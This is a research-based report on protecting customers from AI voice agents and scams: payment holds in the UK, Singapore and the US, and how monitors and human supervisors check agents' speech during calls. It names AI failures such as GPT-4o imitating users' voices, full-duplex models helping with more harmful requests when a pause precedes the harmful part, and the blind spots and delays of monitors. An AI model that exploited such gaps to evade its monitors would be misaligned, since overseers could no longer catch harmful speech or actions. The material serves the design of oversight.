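| Finish the call first | Saves a draft and accepts approval only after the customer has hung up | The customer, by approving at once | Stay on a second phone |
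| Written terms | Sends the details and waits for a reply | The customer, by accepting them unread | Tell the customer which boxes to tick |
| Independent callback | Asks the customer to ring the builder on a number from an old invoice | The customer, by saying they have done it | Supply a number "to save time" |
| Trusted contact | Alerts someone the customer named earlier | The customer, who still decides | Demand secrecy, or be the contact |
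| Timed hold | Waits an hour or several days before paying | The bank, and the customer if the bank allows early release | Coach the customer's answers, or suggest another bank |
| Reversible period | Acts now but lets the customer undo it | The customer, by letting the period run out | Reassure the customer until it ends |

The callback suits this request best because it checks the one fact that matters, whether the builder really changed accounts. The number must come from a source other than the suspicious email, since most of the few people who phoned the fake agency in the Rush experiment went along with it.

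Letting the customer reverse a decision afterwards works for a hotel room with free cancellation. For payments such as bank transfers, the agent should instead wait before sending the money, because a criminal can empty the receiving account before the customer has second thoughts.

Even a short hold could have helped Susan, a scam victim interviewed for Which?. A message that seemed to come from her daughter said the daughter had a new phone and needed £2,240 for a loan that was "due yesterday". Susan was caring for her father, who had just left hospital, and felt she had no time to look into it. She sent the money and recognised the scam only when the scammer asked for another £3,100. An hour's hold, with a suggestion that she ring her daughter's usual number, would have given her a reason to check before she paid.

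### Is the wait worth it?

A delay is worthwhile if:

**chance of a mistake or fraud × chance that the delay catches it × loss avoided > cost of waiting**

Suppose 0.5% of a bank's £5,000 transfers are mistaken or fraudulent, and a delay would catch 40% of those. Out of 1,000 transfers, five are bad and the delay stops two, which saves £10,000. That is £10 per transfer, so the delay makes sense if the expense and inconvenience to the average customer are worth less than £10. At the same rates, delaying a £20 purchase saves an average of only 4 pence, which is too little to justify almost any wait.

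These figures are invented, as are the variations below.

| Request | Chance it is bad | Chance the delay catches it | Loss avoided | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 purchase | 0.5% | 40% | £20 | 4p |
| £5,000 transfer | 0.5% | 40% | £5,000 | £10 |
| Same, but the bank could later recover half | 0.5% | 40% | £2,500 | £5 |
| £5,000 transfer with warning signs | 5% | 40% | £5,000 | £100 |
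| Same, with a scammer coaching the customer | 5% | 10% | £5,000 | £25 |

Whether an action can be undone affects how much loss a delay can avoid. If the customer can undo the action later without expense or harm, a delay avoids almost no loss and the agent should act. If the agent is about to send someone's medical records to a stranger, the loss would be large, though hard to quantify, because the records can't be retrieved.

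The rule also applies to each extra day. If an hour's hold catches 30% of bad £5,000 transfers and a four-day hold catches 40%, the additional days are worth only £2.50 per transfer at the 0.5% rate, compared with £7.50 for the first hour. They also cause most of the inconvenience.

A company may not bear all of these costs itself. British banks have had to reimburse many victims of payment scams since October 2024, so holding a payment can save the bank money while the customer waits. This gives banks a reason to hold too many payments. A company selling something has the opposite incentive, and it can even penalize waiting by making its offer expire when the call ends. Operators should not count a deadline they invented as a reason to decide sooner.

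### Four business days in the United Kingdom

British banks used to have little power to delay payments. They could warn a customer about a suspected scam but generally had to carry out a valid instruction, as Evans and Patel (2024) explain in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*. An authorised push payment is one that the customer makes personally, as Susan did.

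HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) changed this on 30 October 2024 for sterling payments within the UK. A bank may now delay a payment if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, and it can use the delay only to contact the customer or another relevant party, such as the police. The delay can last until the end of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order, so a payment ordered on a Thursday could wait until the following Wednesday. The bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything they need to do.

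The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, sets out how banks should use this power in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). Suspicion needs a factual basis, and an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. A first payment to a builder would therefore justify a question from a voice agent, but probably not a four-day hold. Banks must release a payment as soon as they are satisfied with it, instead of routinely waiting until the fourth day.

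During the delay, the money stays in the customer's account but the customer cannot spend it. If the builder adds a late-payment charge, the bank must cover it. But if the customer misses an investment opportunity because of the delay, the bank owes nothing, so the customer bears some of the cost of a false alarm.

Banks told the FCA that if they refuse a payment, a customer who trusts the fraudster may make it through another bank. The FCA therefore made clear that a bank may use the delay to talk the customer out of paying. It also expects banks will probably need staff whom customers can reach in real time, in a branch or by phone. A voice agent that could only repeat that the payment was on hold would fall short of this.

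The FCA asked banks to record the reason for each delay, its length, and whether the payment eventually went through. It does not appear to have published the totals, so the public cannot tell how much fraud the delays have stopped or how many genuine payments they have held up. Even complete figures could mislead, because a payment that goes through after a delay looks like a false alarm but may come from a victim who insisted on paying.

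### Customers with a cover story

Some victims insist on paying and mislead the bank to do so. In *Combating romance fraud* (2025), the FCA reviewed how firms handle scams in which a criminal pretends to be a friend or lover. The review covered 60 cases at six firms, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on detecting and responding to romance fraud from PSPs* (2025). In 42% of the cases, the victim did not give the true reason for a payment when the bank asked, the FCA reports in *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams*.

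This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on asking customers what a payment is for. The two main tactics described in the interviews for Which? were creating urgency and coaching customers past bank warnings, as Ruth's and Aliyah's callers did.

Neither source is a fair test of bank warnings, because both cover only victims and leave out customers who read a warning and cancelled the payment. To measure how well warnings work, a bank would have to show different versions to randomly chosen customers and track what happened to their payments, including genuine payments that customers abandoned.

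The FCA cases also show a weakness in applying the decision rule to one payment at a time. One victim made 403 payments totalling £72,000 over a year without the bank noticing the pattern, according to TechRepublic's *UK Banks Pressed to Act as Romance Scams Cost Victims £100m*. The average payment was about £179. With a 0.5% risk and a 40% catch rate, delaying one of these would be worth only 36 pence, so the bank would approve every payment without delay. The bank needs to apply the rule to the running total for each recipient, and a voice agent that handles each call separately would have to look up that total.

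Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review combating romance fraud* (2025) notes that some firms' detection systems sometimes deferred high-risk payments. The customer's explanation for a payment may come from the scammer, so an agent deciding whether to defer it should also use facts the scammer cannot supply, such as what the bank knows about the receiving account.

### Singapore's freezes and cooling periods

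Singapore goes further and lets the police stop a person from paying. The Parliament of Singapore's *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2025) lets them issue restriction orders requiring banks to block certain transactions and credit for a scam victim. The police consider whether the person has already sent money and is still in contact with the scammer, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025).

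An order lasts 30 days, and the police can renew it up to five times, so a freeze can last about six months at most. The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that the government presented these orders as a last resort for people like a 64-year-old woman who gave S$400,000 to a supposed lover.

The police had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026. In *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament what had become of them:

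- Nine were still in force.
- Two had ended because they had reached the limit of five extensions.
- One had ended early because the police judged that the person was no longer at risk of paying the scammer.

Time alone does not free everyone from a scammer's influence. The ministry did not report whether the two people whose orders expired later lost more money, which would be the best test of whether a six-month freeze prevents losses or only postpones them.

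Ten of the 12 people asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police agreed each time. A member of parliament had asked about gentler restrictions, such as a spending limit, that would spare people these requests. The banks said this would require major changes to their systems, and the government decided not to make it a priority.

Most Singaporeans are more likely to encounter milder forms of deferral. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) says the major banks impose waiting periods when a customer raises a transaction limit or changes contact details. Since October 2025, banks have also blocked or held transfers that would drain most of a large balance. About 589,000 customers have used a feature called Money Lock to put almost S$49 billion out of reach of online banking.

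Scam losses fell by 17.9% to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, compared with the same period in 2025. The delays shouldn't be credited with this fall, because phone companies were also blocking tens of millions of calls, the police were shutting down scam websites, and the courts had started sentencing scammers to caning. Only 18 restriction orders had been issued by the end of June, far too few to explain much of the fall in a country with 16,821 scam cases in six months.

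Losses to one type of fraud, business email scams, nearly tripled, from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million. In a common version, an email that seems to come from a supplier gives new bank details for an invoice, as in the builder example. A waiting period may do little here because the customer believes the invoice is real and has no reason to use the time to check. Calling the supplier on a number already on file would expose the fraud in minutes.

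Singapore also has a scam helpline, 1799, which receives around 500 calls a day. About 84% of all its calls have come from people asking whether something is a scam. A voice agent that defers a payment could give the customer a number like this, so they can use the wait to check before paying.

### Trusted contacts and American brokers

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) describes rules that require American brokers to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact when someone opens an account. The broker can call this person if it suspects exploitation or cannot reach the customer. The contact cannot trade, withdraw money or overrule the customer.

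In a 2024 survey, 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact. Among those who had not, 81% did not recall anyone asking them to, and 49% were willing. Brokers could get many more customers to name a contact by asking, and a voice agent could ask during a routine call. Brokers also need to explain what the contact is for. NASAA (2026), the association of American state securities regulators, points out that some brokers have not told customers in writing when the broker might call the contact.

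A trusted contact can also be the person taking the money. FINRA's rules allow a broker not to notify anyone it reasonably believes is involved, but the broker may not know who is. Singapore's state pension fund lets members choose up to two people, who receive copies of notifications about important transactions. With two contacts, a dishonest one would have more trouble hiding what they were doing.

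Brokers can also hold a transaction if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or who has an impairment that prevents them from protecting their own interests. The first hold lasts 15 to 25 business days. The broker can extend it by another 30 if it has reported the case to a state authority or a court, and can extend it further if a state agency asks. Ordinary payments such as regular bills must still go through.

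Investigations often take longer than the first hold. In a 2020 survey by FINRA, about 53% of responding firms said they had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. In August, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, to allow holds of up to 145 business days, or about seven months. It also proposed a "speed bump" of up to 10 business days for customers of any age when a broker reasonably believes there is fraud. The broker would use that time to reach the customer away from the scammer and explain how the scam works. Both proposals were still pending on 12 October.

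According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, FINRA has said holds prevented losses of $10,000 to $200,000. These are successful cases, so they do not show how often a hold fails or delays a legitimate withdrawal. FINRA lists possible costs, including missed investments and annoyed customers who leave, but says it cannot estimate their size. The right-hand side of the decision rule therefore cannot yet be filled in, even for the most developed hold scheme in the United States.

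### When waiting does the harm

In an emergency, waiting can do more harm than it prevents. A parent who needs to pay a £5,000 hospital deposit tonight may lose far more from a delay than the £100 that the earlier table allows for a transfer with warning signs. A person who tells a voice agent about chest pain needs to hear the emergency number immediately, and asking them to think it over could be fatal.

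Protective actions should usually be fast for the same reason. If a customer reports a stolen card, delay helps the thief, and the bank can unblock the card later if the customer finds it. Singapore's pension fund follows this principle by giving members aged 55 and over a switch that shuts off online access and stops withdrawals immediately. An agent could likewise block a card on the first request but require a further check before unblocking it or raising its limit.

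Scammers invent emergencies because they know people make exceptions for them. The agent cannot tell a real crisis from a false one by how upset the caller sounds. It can often replace the wait with a faster check, such as a call to the hospital's published number or a transfer to a member of staff who can decide within minutes. It can also release part of the money, such as £200 for a stranded traveller's hotel tonight, while the bank looks into the other £4,800. Similarly, people under restriction orders in Singapore can still buy groceries.

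### Three objections to delay

Many people will feel that adults should be free to send their own money, even unwisely. Chris Iacovella, who heads an American securities industry group, objected to "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong, as reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*. The complaint has some force, since false alarms hold up honest customers' money.

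The objection is weakest against delays that customers choose. Someone who locks their savings or asks for a day's wait on large transfers is using their own judgement in advance, when nobody is pressing them. A short hold against the customer's wishes is also defensible if the bank has specific evidence of deception, because a person who has been lied to about where the money is going has not really decided to send it there. This argument weakens with time. If the customer has heard the evidence and still wants to pay weeks later, the bank or the police need a much stronger reason to continue the hold than they needed on the first day.

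Delays also cause people to abandon tasks. A customer who has to call back tomorrow may forget, and then miss a rent payment or lose a booking. The agent can reduce this by saving the request, sending a reminder and letting the customer finish in one step. Some customers drop a request because they have reconsidered and decided against it, which is not a failure. A company could ask a sample of customers why they didn't finish.

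The most worrying objection is that companies will use deferral for their own benefit. A gym's voice agent could answer every cancellation request by sending written terms, suggesting a few days' thought and asking the customer to ring back. The decision rule doesn't justify these apparent safeguards here, because a customer who cancels by mistake can usually rejoin the next day. Delay therefore avoids little loss, while each month of waiting costs the customer another fee. The agent should cancel at once and offer a period in which the customer can change their mind. If it really needs to verify who is calling, the cancellation should still count from the day of the first request.

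### When the agent makes the call

An agent that phones someone unexpectedly should not normally ask them to agree to anything consequential during that call. The person has had no chance to prepare, and waiting does little harm because an honest company can keep its offer open until the next day. The agent could explain the offer, send the terms and let the person reply through a number or app they already know.

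Companies would lose some sales under this rule. Some people would intend to reply, forget, and miss a deal they wanted. Others would have agreed only because someone was on the line waiting for an answer, and the rule exists to protect them.

The rule needs exceptions for answers that protect the person or are easy to undo. If a bank's agent asks whether a customer has just tried to spend £900 in Lisbon and the customer says no, the agent can block the payment immediately. Fake bank calls often open with the same question, but the caller then asks the customer to move money or read out a code, and an honest agent should never ask for either. A clinic's agent could offer a free appointment that evening and book it on a spoken yes, provided the patient can cancel without a charge.

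Better caller identification would solve only part of the problem. Singapore's major banks have started sending customers an app notification when they call, so that customers can confirm the caller is genuine. The notification doesn't help customers judge whether the bank is offering them a good loan, and they still need time after the call to do that.

A company could test the rule by having its agent ask half of the people it phones for an immediate decision and the other half for a reply the next day. Besides counting sales, it would need to compare how many customers in each group later cancelled, complained or said they had misunderstood what they were buying.

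## Can software or a supervisor step in during a call?

Software can cut off a conversation within a few seconds, but by then the person has often heard the words it was meant to block. A human supervisor takes even longer. Both can stop a payment more easily than they can stop a sentence, because the application can hold a payment while someone checks it.

### How long it takes to check speech

A company can remove an unsafe chat message from the screen, sometimes before the user has read it, but it can't take back audio that has already played. So a monitor has to check the audio before it plays, cut it off partway through, or correct it afterwards.

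In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) timed several AI systems as they judged whether audio clips were safe. Their monitor, also called AudioGuard, took 1.4 seconds per clip on average and judged 87% of clips correctly. Gemini 3 took 3.2 seconds and got 74% right, and GPT-Audio took 2.5 seconds and got 67% right. The comparison favours AudioGuard because it ran on a local machine while the other two answered over the internet, and because the researchers trained it on the same list of risks that they used to build part of the test.

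Suppose a monitor needs two seconds of an agent's speech and then takes 1.4 seconds to judge it. The table assumes the agent produces speech as fast as it plays it, at about 150 words a minute.

| When the monitor acts | Extra delay before each reply | What the user hears of an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audio plays | 3.4 seconds | Nothing |
| While the audio plays | None | About 3.4 seconds, or eight words |
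| Afterwards | None | All of it |

A sentence as short as "You can stop taking the tablets from today" can do harm. A later correction helps only if the user is still on the line and has not yet acted on the advice.

But holding every reply for 3.4 seconds would spoil the conversation. Callers would wonder whether the line had dropped, and the agent's "mhm" would arrive in the middle of their next sentence. Uberti and Malkani explain that GPT-Live responds in under a second by minimising buffering, which leaves little time for a check before the audio plays. An agent that writes its reply before speaking could check the text first and avoid most of the delay. Another option is to delay only risky statements, such as prices or medical instructions.

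Designers of text chatbots have tried several ways to check a reply as the model writes it. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each finished sentence and releases only those that pass. In speech, a 15-word sentence lasts six seconds, so waiting for each sentence to finish could cause a long delay. The system in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates from the first part of a reply whether the rest is likely to be harmful, so it can step in earlier. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a narrower method that enforces a fixed rule exactly but cannot recognise a paraphrase. This method might suit a rule such as never reading out a full card number, because it would need to hold back only the last few digits.

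### Requests that turn harmful halfway

Checking what the user says is not enough either, because a full-duplex agent can start answering before the request is complete. In *When Intent Arrives Late*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2026) wrote 98 pairs of spoken requests that began identically, for example with "Could you help me draft a news piece about…", but had one harmless ending and one harmful ending. They inserted a pause of up to 1.5 seconds just before the requests diverged and played the recordings to four full-duplex models.

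| Model | Began answering before the purpose was clear, with a 1.5-second pause | Helped with harmful requests, no pause → 1.5 seconds | Helped with harmless requests, no pause → 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 64% | 60% → 73% | 99% → 100% |
| Moshi | 36% | 32% → 43% | 61% → 59% |
| FLM-Audio | 96% | 46% → 18% | 72% → 38% |
| VoiceChat-11B | 42% | 3% → 12% | 77% → 81% |

Three of the models helped with more harmful requests after the pause. FLM-Audio helped with fewer, but only because it became less helpful overall. In a subset of 25 requests, the researchers moved the pause to just after the harmful purpose became clear, and the models almost never started early. The timing of the information therefore mattered as well as the silence.

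Harmful help increased by only 9 to 13 requests out of 98 for each model, and "helping" included asking a question in order to proceed. Xiao and colleagues did not test GPT-Live. Still, if a monitor waits for the user's whole request, the agent may already be talking, so the monitor needs to check the agent's speech as well.

### What OpenAI checks during a conversation

OpenAI's GPT-Live system card says that a system checks both the user's speech and the model's output during the conversation. If it detects something potentially unsafe, it can interrupt the model, steer it towards a different answer, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases it can end the conversation. OpenAI may also notify a linked parent if a teenager shows signs of possible self-harm.

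OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 with the previous voice model on difficult recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and on synthetic speech that targeted particular safety rules. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Category | User recordings, previous model → GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech, previous model → GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.76 → 0.97 |
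| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.57 → 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.90 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.72 → 0.98 |

The fall in the emotional-reliance score on user recordings was not statistically significant. OpenAI notes that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous than synthetic ones, which may be why scores on the two tests moved in different directions. Reliance can also build up over weeks, so a check on one reply may miss it. OpenAI is adding longer-term monitoring for this reason.

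The improvements may look larger than they are because OpenAI built both tests around cases its earlier models were likely to handle badly. More importantly, the scores rate the model's answers, and OpenAI gives no figures for how fast the live checks act, how much unsafe speech they miss or how often they interrupt harmless talk. Its red-teamers, who try to make a system misbehave, worked with the system-level safeguards switched off.

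The red-teamers covered scams and manipulation, but the card gives no separate results for either. It also reports no tests of consent to consequential actions, such as whether the agent waits for a clear yes before it sends money. A monitor for harmful content would not flag an agent saying "Done, four hundred to Dan", even if the money had gone to Dana.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes software that checked the model's voice during speech generation and blocked any voice other than the approved one. OpenAI used it because GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice. In OpenAI's tests, the software caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms in English were false. Checking a voice is easier than recognising a manipulative offer, because the software can compare the sound with a known voice and doesn't need to interpret what the agent means.

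The older card also includes a measure of persuasion, unlike the GPT-Live card. Spoken conversations with GPT-4o shifted political opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person did. OpenAI's testers also saw some signs that interruptions made GPT-4o's safety behaviour less reliable. That evidence is anecdotal and concerns an old model, but the effect would be worth testing again because full-duplex systems encourage interruptions.

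### Scam warnings on phones

Phone companies already monitor live calls for signs of fraud, though they watch the caller and not a voice agent. *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time* (Kim, 2026) reports that Samsung and all three mobile carriers in South Korea warn users of possible fraud during calls. Samsung's feature is on by default on newer phones and has two warning levels, for suspected and detected fraud. SK Telecom's app warns users with a pop-up, a sound and a vibration.

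KT, another carrier, reports that its accuracy rose from 90.3% to 97.2% during 2025. The 90.3% figure came from 1,528 calls that the software had already flagged, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage*, so it does not show how many scams the software missed. KT acknowledged false alarms on ordinary calls about bills and payments but, according to Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones*, did not publish their rate. The 16 billion won in the headline is about what 392 confirmed cases would have cost if each had ended in an average loss, but some of those people might have hung up anyway.

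False alarms matter because most calls are honest. Suppose one call in 1,000 is a scam, and the software catches 95% of scams but wrongly flags 1% of honest calls. In 100,000 calls, it would catch 95 scams and raise 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten warnings would be wrong. Even if it flagged only 0.1% of honest calls, about half of its warnings would be wrong.

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the warning. In *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2025) had five language models check Chinese call transcripts for signs of a scam after each speaker's turn. On one set of transcripts that included honest calls deliberately full of suspicious words, 30% of the warnings from Baidu's ERNIE-3.5 were false. In one example, the detector flagged a flight rebooking because the airline's agent mentioned a payment.

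When ERNIE could answer "uncertain", false warnings fell to 15%, but it caught 94% of the scams instead of all of them. In a call from a fake police officer, this option delayed the warning from the sixth utterance to the tenth, when the caller was already asking for ID card details. The models did better on transcripts of real calls, where at most 6% of any model's warnings were false. That share would probably be higher in ordinary phone traffic, where scams are much rarer than in the test.

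Some newer systems work directly from the audio. Vo, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Warning Comes Too Late*, describe one that gives its first score after ten seconds and updates it every two seconds. When it scored pairs of complete synthetic calls, one a scam and one honest, it gave the scam the higher score 99.5% of the time. But it was trained to judge whole calls correctly, and Vo and colleagues conclude that better early warnings will require training for speed as well.

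A warning is also more useful if it tells people what to refuse. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict if a scam call would lead to a request for personal information or for money. Of its synthetic Chinese calls, 86% reached a request for information and 6% a demand for money. In about 36% of the calls with a demand for money, the caller had not asked for information first, so a detector that waited for a request for information would miss those calls.

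Google's Scam Detection is off by default and never runs on calls with the user's contacts. It is available on Pixel phones in 12 countries and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the United States. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* gives no error rates for it, and Google's *Use Scam Detection* says it is "not 100% accurate". A Counterpoint Research comparison of phones rated Android's protection highly, but it is weak evidence about call warnings. The footnotes to Google's *How Android protects you from scams* (2025) credit the research jointly to Google and show that it assessed features that are on by default.

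In an independent test of the 2024 beta version, a journalist's colleague posed as a scammer, and the software gave no alert in three staged scams, even when the journalist read out his Social Security number. A script that Google supplied triggered the alert once in two attempts, according to Android Authority's *I easily scammed Google's new Scam Detection feature* (2024). Google said it preferred to warn only when it was almost certain, so that people would take the alert seriously. The test was informal and is now two years old, and the current version may do better.

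A person holding a phone to their ear may not see a warning on the screen. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested spoken warnings, such as "This call is likely a scam", by phoning blind and sighted participants the day before they expected to take part. People heeded the warnings, but in a longer call a scammer could tell the victim to expect a warning and ignore it, as Aliyah's caller did with her bank's warning.

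### Who else hears the call?

Software that monitors a call listens to both people on it, and one of them may not know. Google and the Korean carrier LG Uplus analyse calls on the phone itself instead of sending the audio to a server. LG Uplus reports 95% accuracy with this approach, according to GSMA's *Real time On device Vishing Detection and Anti DeepVoice Protection* (2025).

Keeping everything on the phone also limits who can help. KT planned to pass its alerts to K-Bank, an online bank, so that the bank could suspend withdrawals. SK Telecom can alert a family member, according to OECD's *SK Telecom Launches AI-Driven Family Alert System to Prevent Voice Phishing* (2026). Both approaches bring in someone the scammer is not talking to, which often helped the Social Security scam's targets. However, they also reveal something about a private call.

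Monitoring one call at a time misses some scams. *ORACLE* (2026) points out that detectors built for a single call or message thread are poorly suited to scams that develop over several contacts. Software that followed all of a person's calls and apps might detect more scams, but it would intrude much more on their privacy.

### How many calls can one supervisor follow?

A company can also have staff watch its voice agents. OpenAI gave no figures in its September announcement for how often its Presence product passes a call to a person or how long customers wait.

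One person cannot closely follow many calls at once. A conversation produces about 150 words a minute and a typical adult reads about 240, so a supervisor reading transcripts without a break could keep up with fewer than two calls. Attention also fades. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people watching a dial for rare signals began to miss more of them within about half an hour.

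Companies can instead have software or the agent alert a supervisor when a call needs one. The supervisor can then cover more calls, but customers may have to wait. Suppose calls last five minutes and arrive at random, and one in ten needs a supervisor for two minutes. If the supervisor is busy for a fraction *b* of the time, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) minutes.

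| Calls in progress, on average | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 15 seconds |
| 10 | 40% | 40 seconds |
| 15 | 60% | 1.5 minutes |
| 20 | 80% | 4 minutes |

Going from 10 calls to 20 makes the wait six times as long. Even a 15-second wait is too long to stop a harmful sentence, but it is short enough to stop a payment that the application is holding. The agent should therefore hold the action as soon as it raises the alert, and tell the customer it is waiting for a colleague.

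The supervisor also needs time to catch up. Reading the full transcript of a five-minute call takes about three minutes, while reading a 60-word summary takes 15 seconds. But if the agent misheard the payee, its summary will probably repeat the mistake. So the supervisor should also see the pending payment and the part of the transcript that led to it, and ask the customer to restate the request.

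False alarms also take up the supervisor's time. If half of the alerts are unnecessary, the supervisor wastes half of their effort and may grow careless, as Anthropic's testers did.

### What each can notice

Software can compare a call with thousands of others, which no customer can do. It can recognise a known scammer's voice or a familiar script, and it can check whether the payee in the payment order matches the name the agent just read aloud. Fear and flattery do not affect it. *SENTRY* (2026) aims to recognise a synthetic voice within the first seconds of a call, though that would not show whether the caller was honest.

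The customer knows things that are not in the audio, such as whether they hired a builder, whether they can afford a two-year contract, and whether a "no" said to someone nearby was about the offer. Monitoring software may not flag a polite, accurate offer that is a bad deal for this customer. A supervisor can ask about such things and make exceptions, but knows less about the customer's life than the customer and has less time than the software.

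The monitor and the customer can help each other if the monitor gives the customer a fact to judge, such as who owns the receiving account. A warning such as "This may be fraud" leaves a frightened person to decide whether to trust the software or the caller. For a consequential request, the application could let the customer, the software or the supervisor pause the action, but still require the customer's clear approval before it proceeds. A false alarm would then delay the customer, and a payment would still need the customer's approval if the monitor detected nothing.
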